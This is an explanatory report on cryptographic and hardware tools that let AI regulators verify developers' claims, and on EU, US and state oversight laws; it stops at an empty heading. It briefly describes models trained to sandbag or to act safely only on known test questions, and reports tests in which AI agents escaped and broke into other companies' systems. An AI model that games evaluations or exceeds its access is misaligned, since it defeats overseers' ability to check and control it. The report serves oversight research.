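# Cryptographic and Information Security Tools for AI Regulators

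## What problem do these tools address, and how do they work in principle?

Cryptographic and information security tools let AI regulators check a developer's claims about an AI system without exposing the developer's secrets. Some are mathematical, such as short fingerprints of files, or proofs that reveal only that a statement is true. Others depend on chips with special security features. Most are older than today's AI, and web browsers use several whenever they open a secure page. Their use on AI models is recent, and much of it is still experimental.

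An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learns in training. These fit in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model. A regulator that asks how a developer made the file, or how the model behaves, is asking about one of the company's most valuable assets.

### Two claims that a regulator cannot check

Suppose a developer reports that it trained a new model on a certain collection of data, using 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure the amount of computation in training). It also reports that the model answered only 14 of 200 questions correctly in a test of knowledge useful for making biological weapons. To check the training claim, the regulator would need the data, the training code and the weights so that it could repeat some of the training. To check the score, it would have to test the model itself and confirm that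 it was the one in the report. Even if the law entitles the regulator to all of this, storing a leading model's weights would make it a target for thieves. Without the weights, the regulator has to rely on the developer's word, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates self-reported test results as easy to collect but of very little value on their own.

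A 2026 dispute shows how much depends on access to the weights. In February, a senior Trump administration official said that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced, which US rules keep out of China. The official would not say how the government knew this, according to *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Outsiders therefore had no way to judge the claim.

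In November, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published technical evidence in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Training starts from pseudo-random numbers, and their arrangement in the weights depends on how many processor cores the chip has. A few of these numbers remain almost unchanged after training. DePue searched some 6 trillion combinations of random seed and layout for those that reproduce the surviving numbers. For six models from four Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, the layout matched a Blackwell chip. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware. No outside group has fully repeated the tests on physical chips, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news report.

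DePue could do this only because the companies had published their weights. When a developer keeps its weights private, an outsider has nothing comparable to examine. Even complete weights point only to the type of chip on which the model was initialized, which makes it likely that the model was trained on similar chips. They do not show where the chips were, how the companies got access to them or whether anyone broke the export rules.

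### Secrets on both sides

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular of a report it wrote with the research institute RAND, identifies 38 distinct ways of attacking weights, by attackers who range from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. Methods are harder to guard than weights, which sit in files that a company can lock away. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways to steal the know-how that makes AI systems better, and notes that some of this know-how can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. An inspector can therefore leave with valuable information without copying anything. Training data also raises privacy concerns for the people who appear in it.

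The evaluator, the outside body that tests a model, also needs to keep its questions secret. A developer that knew them in advance could hide a dangerous ability by training its model to do badly on only those questions. It could also train the model to behave safely only on those questions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives both as reasons for keeping a test's content from the developer.

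A developer that cannot see the questions cannot tell whether they are designed to extract the model piece by piece. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) says that the developer can insist on a strict limit to how much information leaves the test. A pass-or-fail verdict is one bit. The weights of a model with 100 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, total 1.6 trillion bits, so even a million verdicts would carry less than a millionth of that amount. The testing program can also let the evaluator run the model while blocking any attempt to read individual weights. Showing the developer more of the test would reassure it further, but would also make the test easier to cheat.

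### Integrity and confidentiality

Computer scientists call the party that makes a claim the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. Here the prover is usually the developer, and the verifier is a regulator or an auditor acting for the regulator. The verifier wants integrity, meaning that the claimed computation was run with the named model and data, and that nobody altered the result. The prover wants confidentiality, meaning that the check reveals nothing beyond the agreed answer. A verifier also wants confidentiality if its questions are secret.

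A developer can easily make its claims testable or keep its secrets, but doing both is harder. Publishing its weights, code and data would let anyone with enough computing power test its claims but would expose its secrets, while sending in a one-page summary would protect them but prove nothing. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws a related distinction between monitoring, which gives a regulator a report of what happened, and verification, which gives it grounds for believing the report.

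*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) considers a company that offers an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and promises to run it behind a publicly known safety filter. The company may misconfigure the filter through negligence or dishonestly leave it out, and the user can't tell from the answer alone. The user needs evidence that the filter ran on that particular answer, and the company needs to keep the agent's code private. The user's message doesn't have to be hidden from the company, which usually handles it anyway. Choosing a tool therefore requires first listing what must be kept secret and from whom.

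### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The hash function SHA-256 turns any file, whether one sentence or a terabyte of weights, into a string of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a hash to an unknown file, or to find two files with the same hash. A regulator that holds the hash can later check whether a file the developer hands over is the original, without storing the file itself.

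A digital signature ties a message to its sender. The signer uses a private key to produce signatures, and anyone can check them with the matching public key. Even someone who has collected many signed messages cannot feasibly forge a signature on a new one. If a developer signs its training report, it cannot plausibly disown the report later, and nobody can change the text in transit without invalidating the signature, but the report may still be false.

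A commitment is a published value that fixes some data now and keeps them hidden until later, like a locked box handed over without its key. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) state in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* that a commitment must be *hiding*, so that the published value reveals nothing about the data, and *binding*, so that nobody can later open it to show different data.

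A bare hash is binding but does not always hide. If the data could only be "yes" or "no", anyone could hash both words and see which one matches. The remedy is to mix in a long random number. The developer publishes

c = H(r, m),

where m is the data, r the random number and H the hash function. To open the commitment it hands over r and m, and the verifier computes the hash again and compares.

A commitment is useful because it is made in advance. A developer that commits to its list of training data before an audit cannot tailor the list to the auditor's questions. Likewise, an evaluator can commit to its questions before it receives a model, and later show that it did not choose them to make that model look bad.

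### Checking one file out of a million

A training set may contain millions of files. If the developer committed to them by hashing them all together, it would have to reveal every file to prove anything about one of them. A Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, lets the developer prove that a particular file is in the set without revealing the others.

For example, a developer with eight data files first hashes each one to get h1 to h8. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, so h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 together, and h34, h56 and h78 are made the same way. Repeating this step gives h1234 and h5678, which cover four files each. Finally, the developer hashes those two together to get a single value, the root, and publishes it.

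A month later the regulator asks for file 3. The developer hands over the file and the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The regulator then does the following.

1. It hashes file 3 itself, which gives h3.
2. It combines h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. It combines h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. It combines h1234 with h5678 and compares the result with the published root.

If the two values agree, file 3 is the file to which the developer committed a month ago. Had the developer changed a comma in it since, h3 would be different, and so would every hash above it. The regulator has seen none of the other seven files. (It has seen h4, which could betray a very predictable file 4, so a careful developer mixes a random number into each file's hash, as in the commitment above.)

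Checking one file out of eight takes three hashes, and each doubling of the number of files adds one more. Checking one file out of about a million (2²⁰) therefore takes twenty hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

The regulator should choose the files at random, after the developer has published the root. If one file in a hundred contains something forbidden, 300 random picks will miss all of them about 5% of the time. If the forbidden material is in a single file out of a million, 300 picks will almost certainly miss it.

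### Public logs

A commitment is evidence of what a developer held on a given date only if others agree on the date and the published value. A transparency log establishes both. It is a public record that its operator can add entries to, but nobody can change or remove an entry without others being able to notice.

The web already relies on such logs. Browsers trust a website because it has a certificate from a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the identity of websites. But a careless authority can issue a certificate to an impostor. RFC Editor's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a technical standard for the internet, describes how certificates are recorded in public logs that anyone may watch. Each log is a Merkle tree that only grows, and a few hashes are enough to prove that today's tree still contains yesterday's. Anyone with a signed timestamp for an entry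 can request proof that the log contains it, and if the log does not supply that proof, this is evidence that it is not working properly.

A developer could record the hash of every model version and test report in a log of this kind. If outsiders keep copies of the log and compare them, the developer could not later withdraw an embarrassing result, though it could still choose not to log the result in the first place.

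### Proving a statement without showing the evidence

Opening a commitment reveals the data, but the regulator often needs only a fact about the data, such as that a certain model gave a certain answer. A zero-knowledge proof can establish such a fact without revealing the data.

A standard illustration has a colour-blind verifier and two balls, one red and one green, which look identical to him. The prover wants to convince him that they differ in colour without revealing which is which. The verifier puts both balls behind his back, brings one out, hides it again, and then brings out either the same ball or the other one. The prover tells him whether he switched. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and she would be right half the time. Her chance of guessing right twenty times in a row would be 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million.

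The example has the three properties that Balan and colleagues require of any zero-knowledge proof:

- *Completeness*: an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of a true statement. With balls of different colours, the prover passes every round.
- *Soundness*: a prover cannot convince an honest verifier of a false statement. In practice this allows for a tiny chance of luck, which more rounds make smaller.
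- *Zero knowledge*: the verifier learns only that the statement is true. He already knew whether he had switched the balls, so he could have written down the correct answers himself, and hearing them teaches him nothing about which ball is red.

For an AI model, the statement might be that the model whose weights match this published commitment gave this answer to this question. The prover rewrites the model's arithmetic as a very large set of equations and proves that it knows numbers, including the secret weights, that satisfy all of them. The prover can avoid the back-and-forth with the verifier by deriving the random challenges from a hash of its own earlier messages, whose output it cannot control. The result is a single file that any number of verifiers can check. Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model. As of 2025, Balan and colleagues knew of no system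 that linked such proofs all the way from the raw data to a model's answers.

### Secure enclaves and attestation

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a hardware-protected area in which a program can work on data that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. Cloud companies have begun to offer enclaves for AI. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the aim as keeping the model's weights secret from the cloud operator and the users' inputs secret from the company that supplies the model. A regulator faces the same problem, with test questions in place of users' inputs.

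Trust in an enclave starts from attestation, a message signed by the hardware that identifies the software running inside. Details vary, but a test of a secret model with secret questions could run like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator read the code of the testing program and agree on it.
2. The enclave starts the program and creates a fresh pair of keys.
3. The hardware signs an attestation that contains a hash of the program and the new public key. The signing key sits in the chip, and the manufacturer vouches for it.
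4. Each side checks that the hash is that of the agreed program. The developer then encrypts the weights so that only this enclave can open them, and the evaluator does the same with the questions.
5. The program hashes the weights, runs the test and releases the score, together with the hash of the model that earned it.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a similar protocol. The hash in the last step lets the regulator check later whether the model on sale is the one that was tested.

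Running a model in an enclave is much faster than producing a zero-knowledge proof about it, but requires more trust. The proof's security depends on mathematics that many people have tried to break. An enclave is secure only if the manufacturer designed the chip without exploitable flaws and keeps its own keys safe, and if nobody has tampered with the chip since it was made. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current enclaves, although the UK AI Security Institute has already used some of them in a pilot with Anthropic.

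### What a commitment leaves open

A commitment prevents a developer from changing a record unnoticed, but it doesn't ensure that the record was true or complete to begin with. In the Merkle tree example, the developer could have made up file 3 before publishing the root, and the file would still pass all four of the regulator's checks. Even if all eight files are genuine, the developer could have also trained on a ninth that it never put in the tree, and the root would still match.

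Baker and colleagues classify rule violations by what the developer declares. A developer may make a false declaration, declare the violation truthfully and hope that nobody notices, or carry out an unreported training run, either in a data centre that the verifier knows about or in one that it doesn't. Commitments help mainly against false declarations, because they prevent the developer from changing its account when the verifier repeats part of the work or asks for a proof. Neither commitments nor zero-knowledge proofs can reveal a hidden data centre. For example, a valid proof that the developer trained model A on the committed data doesn't show whether model B exists.

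A system of checks is about as strong as its weakest part, because a developer bent on cheating will choose the route where it is least likely to get caught. If an agency had a 95% chance of exposing a false training record but a 20% chance of finding a secret data centre (invented figures), its chance of catching a determined cheat would be close to 20%, and better cryptography for training records would not improve it.

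No verification tool can correct a rule that limits the wrong quantity. For example, an agency may prove that a training run stayed below a set number of FLOP, but the model may still be dangerous.

### From carelessness to deliberate deception

How many of these tools a regulator needs depends on how likely it thinks companies are to deceive it. Auditing has long distinguished error from fraud, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) uses that distinction to define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels rank audits by how well their conclusions would hold up if the company were deceiving the auditor. The paper's cost estimates are rough, with very high stated uncertainty.

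| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors can detect | What can escape them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Negligence; a favourable selection of test results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
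| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large undisclosed runs if records of computer use are adequate | Compromised monitoring equipment or chips; collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, even fairly small hidden runs | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

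In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 within months. They estimated that, if serious investment began soon, AAL-3 could be reached in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 at the earliest. Their scheme introduces cryptographic records of training at AAL-3 and hardware attestation at AAL-4.

That order looks right for the more demanding tools but too cautious for the simple ones. A careless firm may test one version of a model and release another, and comparing the hashes of the two versions would reveal the mistake with very little effort. It is harder to catch a firm that runs a test ten times and reports only the best score, but making the firm commit to each test before running it would limit this. Detecting outright fraud requires checks that don't rely on the developer's records, such as repeating part of the training or requiring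 a proof. A state that cheats deliberately may also tamper with the chips or the monitoring devices, so the verifier would have to inspect the hardware too. Baker and colleagues, who design verification methods for states determined to hide their activities, think cheaters will probably be able to evade the technical methods until much more research is done.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) sorts possible violators into established developers that are known to the authorities and generally law-abiding, independent researchers with few resources, and covert state projects with secret data centres. A domestic regulator deals mostly with established developers, which are identifiable and could lose their licences, and it can require them to commit to their records. A covert project makes no such commitments, and a verifier must first discover that it exists.

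## What can regulators inspect today, and what do they take on trust?

Under the main laws on advanced AI, regulators start with documents that the developer writes. The laws differ in what officials can do if they doubt a document. As of December 2026, the European Commission can demand access to the model itself, while California, New York and Illinois rely mainly on published reports. The US federal government depends on companies' cooperation.

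### The European Union: documents first, then the model

The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and underlie products such as chatbots. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have the heaviest duties. Under Article 51 (in the European Commission's online text), a model is presumed to be in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under recital 111 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), that total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as the main training run. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, and it can change the threshold as chips and training methods improve.

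A provider works out for itself whether it has passed the threshold. If so, it has two weeks to notify the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit for these models, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*. The provider may base its estimate on the chips it used or on the model's architecture if the figure is accurate to within 30%, and it must keep a record of the method. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep certain documentation and publish a summary of the content it trained on. Those with the most advanced models must also address risks such as loss of control and help with chemical or biological weapons, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to demonstrate compliance. *Brussels Gains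 New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the code's signatories, but not Meta.

These duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them, and it was in a weak position during that time. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported in May 2026 that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. Anthropic had made no such offer for its Mythos model after four or five meetings with the Commission, although the UK AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos directly.

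Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to inspect providers' documents and models without waiting for them to offer. *Article 91* lets it demand a provider's documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. A provider that ignores the request, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model if the documents were insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

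In July, the Commission set out the details in *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. Evaluators may get access to the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model, and the Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. To keep the test questions secret, it can also order the provider to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. But evaluators who query the model from outside can't see whether the provider is keeping a log, so unless they also inspect the servers, they have to trust the provider to obey.

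The provider's secrets are protected in a similar way. The independent experts must keep them confidential, and the Commission has to assess the experts' security arrangements before appointing them. If the Commission later issues preliminary findings against a company, that company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions, including documents from other firms. They may not share any of it with their client, and in exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document if disclosing it would do too much harm. These protections all depend on people keeping their promises. The regulation doesn't mention secure enclaves or cryptographic proofs, but the Commission has to specify the technical means of access in each case and could presumably ask for them.

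The Commission first used its powers on 29 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In the first, the Commission asked recipients, including developers of some of the world's most advanced models, about model security, testing by outside evaluators and monitoring after release. The second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had taken no part in informal talks with the AI Office.

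On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, this time about tests in which their AI agents had escaped and broken into other companies' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked the overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), a Portuguese news report. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen also said that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Fines for misleading answers are little help when a company has not noticed an incident and so cannot report it.

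The Commission is also looking for evidence that doesn't come from the providers. It is building its own secure test environments to examine the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German report. Engineers, contractors and other insiders can use an anonymous whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on someone else's model can file a complaint about its provider. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes both channels.

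### Washington: access by agreement

In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European threshold, along with the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Trump's own Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, contains no such number. It told a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) to draw up a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to thirty days before release. The NSA's director decides which models the framework covers, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Participation is voluntary, and the White House has said it will keep the framework secret, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). Days after the order,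 the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that assesses models, to stop publishing its assessments.

Companies can face heavy pressure even when access is voluntary. De Mooy points to an export control order that shut down Anthropic's most capable models for nineteen days, and to a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Before the order, the White House had asked Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos. As Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* noted at the time, the White House had no specific authority to block a release and no stated threshold for doing so.

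On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The voluntary accord has no legal force, so the government can't use it to make a company show the auditor anything in particular.

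Congress could change this. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which De Mooy discusses, would require transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems. Democrats won both chambers in November, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks those numbers will be hard to reach at today's level of concern.

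### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it places extra duties on large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes the law's requirements. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, before releasing a new frontier model, a report on its capabilities and the results of its safety assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical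 safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Under California's SB 53, a large developer that makes a materially false statement about its compliance faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with revenue of $500 million, that is 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with a European maximum of about 3%. The state can impose the penalty only if someone discovers that the statement was false. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, had a section on third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 and SB 53 left the audits out (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). SB 1047 would also have made cloud computing companies identify their customers (Singer and Phillips-Robins, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI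 Law*, 2025). With that rule, the state could have learned about large training runs from someone other than the developer.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Both laws use the 10²⁶ threshold and impose duties much like California's. Illinois is also the only state so far to require annual audits of large developers by independent third parties, starting in 2028. All three states' laws apply to any developer whose models are available to the state's residents, wherever the developer is based. Only a handful of models exceed the threshold today, but Mondaq cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

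California is also moving towards outside checks. Newsom has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. On 18 November he also recommended legislation that would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and let the state order a company to shut down a model in an emergency (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). Some of the pressure for stricter rules comes from industry. In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

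### Five claims that rest on the developer's word

Most of what these laws require comes down to five claims, and a regulator's means of checking them are uneven.

| Claim | What the developer supplies | Best available check in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing the training used | Its own estimate | The Commission can demand the records behind the estimate |
| What data it used | A public summary (EU) | The Commission can demand fuller documents |
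| How the model did in tests | Its own reports, sometimes with outside evaluators' results | The Commission can test the model itself |
| Which model is in use | A name and version in a document | The Commission can inspect the computers that host it |
| That it has declared every run | Notice of the runs it chooses to declare | Whistleblowers and journalists |

Estimates of computing leave a lot of room even for an honest developer. To estimate from architecture, a common rule of thumb allows six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 15 trillion tokens would therefore use

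6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

just under the European threshold. To estimate from hardware, the developer multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chip's top speed and the share of that speed it actually achieved. The developer supplies the inputs to both calculations. And because the EU allows a 30% error, a model that really used 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP could appear in the records as 0.8 × 10²⁵ without breaking the accuracy rule.

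A dishonest developer has more options, such as leaving out the computing used to generate synthetic data. De Mooy notes that developers can also arrange their work to stay under a threshold, and that later fine-tuning can change what a model does with very little computing. She would therefore use a computing threshold only to decide which models to look at.

Training data is even harder to inspect. A novelist who doesn't find her books in the public summary can't tell whether the developer left them out of the training or only out of the summary. The Commission could ask for the complete list of files, but the developer would supply that list too, so the Commission would still have to trust the developer.

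Regulators can check test results better than other evidence, at least in Europe, because the Commission can run its own tests. It hasn't announced any under Article 92 so far. In November, Virkkunen said that requests for information are always the first step and that investigations could follow.

Even when the Commission tests a model itself, it may not know which model it tested. If the evaluators send their questions through an API, the interface that customers' programs use to reach the model, the provider's servers determine which model answers. The provider could give the evaluators a more cautious version than its customers get, and the answers alone might not reveal the switch. The July regulation has no rule for authenticating models, although EU rules require authentication for documents sent to the Commission. The sender must add a qualified electronic signature, a form of digital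 signature with special legal standing, and the Commission treats the document as never received if it can't verify the signature.

A developer rarely has to state that it carried out no other training runs. It notifies the authorities of the models that pass the threshold, and they assume there are no others. Unlike a false estimate, an undeclared run leaves officials no document to question. The Commission learned of some of the recent break-ins from the press, even though those had victims who could report them. An undeclared training run harms nobody at the time, so it would be much easier to miss.

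### "Trust but verify"

SB 53 follows an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend it in a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. They argue that AI changes so fast that rules written too early may entrench bad policy, while waiting leaves the public exposed to serious risks. Companies have much of the technical expertise. The law therefore lets them design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence, which government bodies can check and lawmakers can use to write better rules. (One of the thirteen writers has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at the Californian office that receives the SB 53 reports.)

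There is a good case for making companies put their claims in writing. An employee can compare a published framework with what happens at work, and SB 53 protects those who report a catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can also sue over a false statement in a required document. The case is weaker on verification, because SB 53 currently requires no outside audit, and a state office that receives a quarterly summary can do little more than read it and ask questions. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that California will have to improve its ability to carry out evaluations and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Newsom's recommendations, eight days later, went further on both standards and testing.

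Executive Order 14409 has a different weakness. The government's reviews of models may well be thorough, but nobody outside the government can check them. De Mooy objects that a developer can't predict whether its model will need a review, and can't challenge a decision without knowing the reasons for it. The public can't tell whether a delay reflects a real danger or a political quarrel.

She accepts that some technical details should stay classified. She cites US export control as a precedent. For decades, the government has published the thresholds that trigger its rules, such as the key length of encryption software, but kept its assessment methods secret. For AI, she wants officials to publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, a time limit for reviews, and yearly figures on how many models they reviewed and the outcomes.

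If the NSA will not publish its criteria, it could publish a cryptographic commitment to them before each review. A court or congressional committee with the right clearance could later open the commitment and confirm that officials had not rewritten the criteria to suit a particular company. Everyone else would still be unable to judge whether the criteria were sensible.

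## Can a regulator check a training run by replaying parts of it?

A regulator can replay parts of a training run if the developer has kept a detailed record of it and someone provides machines that both sides trust. Replay usually exposes large falsehoods in the record but often misses small ones. Researchers have so far tried replay only on models much smaller than today's leading ones.

Replay is possible because training is a long series of small steps. At each step, the computer runs the model on a batch of examples, measures the model's errors and adjusts its weights slightly to reduce them. A verifier that has the weights from before a step, the batch and the settings can repeat the step and check whether the resulting weights match those the developer recorded.

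### What the developer has to record

Researchers call the record a training transcript. A check based on one could run like this:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the training code and the starting weights by publishing their hashes. It also commits to the settings, such as the learning rate (the size of the corrections) and the order of the data.
2. During training, it saves the weights at regular intervals and commits to each saved copy, called a checkpoint. The steps between two checkpoints form a segment.
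3. After training, the verifier chooses some segments at random.
4. For each chosen segment, the developer hands over the checkpoint at the start, the data and the code. The verifier compares their hashes with the commitments and then repeats the steps.
5. The verifier compares its final weights with the developer's next checkpoint.

The developer must commit to the whole training record before it learns which segments the verifier will choose. Otherwise it could be honest in those segments and cheat in the rest. The regulator also has to ask for the record in advance, because nobody can replay a segment whose checkpoints the developer has deleted.

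### The computing total and the size of the sample

In April 2026, Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that neither the EU, the US nor the UK had an independent technical way to verify the computing that developers report. A transcript would help. Meta's published figures for its Llama 3.1 405B model are 405 billion weights and about 15.6 trillion training tokens. The rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token gives

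6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

almost four times the EU threshold. Without a transcript, a regulator has to accept both inputs from the developer. With one, it can count the weights in any checkpoint and confirm, for each segment it replays, how many tokens went in. The total still omits whatever the transcript omits, such as abandoned attempts.

The chance of catching a false segment is the same as for random picks from a Merkle tree. If a transcript has 10,000 segments and 1% of them are false, replaying 300 at random finds at least one false segment with about 95% probability. If only one segment is false, replaying 300 has a 3% chance of finding it. To raise that chance to 95%, the verifier would have to replay 9,500 segments.

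The computing needed for a check depends on how finely the developer divides the run. Replaying 300 segments out of 10,000 takes 3% of the original computing, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Llama model. If the same run had only 1,000 segments, 300 replays would take 30%. Shorter segments therefore reduce the computing needed, but they require more storage. One copy of the Llama weights at 16 bits each takes 810 gigabytes, and common training methods also keep two running averages for every weight, which the verifier needs for an exact replay. At the same precision, 10,000 checkpoints containing all three would fill about 24 petabytes (24 million gigabytes).

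### Proof-of-learning and the noise in the chips

The idea of replaying training began with disputes over ownership. If a thief copies a model and claims to have trained it, the real owner needs a way to prove otherwise. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Proof-of-Learning* that the owner keep checkpoints, a list of which examples went into each batch, and signatures of those examples. They argued that a thief with only the final weights would need at least as much computing to invent a convincing history as to train the model.

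One test of replay used two image classifiers, each trained on 50,000 small pictures for 200 passes through the data. The replays started from the same weights and used the same data in the same order. The error was measured as the gap between the original and replayed weights, divided by the gap between two independently trained models. A score of 0 means a perfect match, and a score of 1 means the replayed model is as different from the original as an independently trained one. Replaying single steps of the smaller model gave an error of about 0.001. Replaying the entire run gave an error of about 0.96, so the final weights were almost unrelated to the originals despite the same starting weights and data order.

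A replay can differ from the original run because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps four digits and has to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,000.4 down to 1,000 both times and ends with 1,000. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then rounds 1,000.8 up to 1,001. A graphics processor splits long sums among thousands of cores and may combine the partial results in whatever order they finish, which can vary from run to run. Another type of chip, or another version of the software, may split the sums differently. The discrepancies are tiny at first, but they accumulate because each training step starts from the weights the last one produced.

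Jia and colleagues therefore had the verifier replay short stretches, each starting from the developer's own checkpoint, and accept any result within a set tolerance. Saving one checkpoint per pass through the data, as developers often do anyway, kept the error well below 1.

They also tried to remove the noise by making the software use a fixed order of operations where possible. For the smaller model, the error over the whole run fell from 0.96 to 0.57, but training became much slower and the model lost more than one percentage point of accuracy. For the larger model, the error did not fall.

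To save computation, the verifier replays the steps that change the weights most in each pass, rather than a random selection, on the grounds that forgeries tend to involve larger jumps than honest training. But a forger who knows this rule can keep the false steps small. Researchers later found ways to forge these records.

A model thief wants to avoid the cost of training, so a forgery that costs as much as training is useless to him. But a developer with something to hide from a regulator has already paid for the training and may be willing to pay more for a forgery.

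### Shavit's scheme

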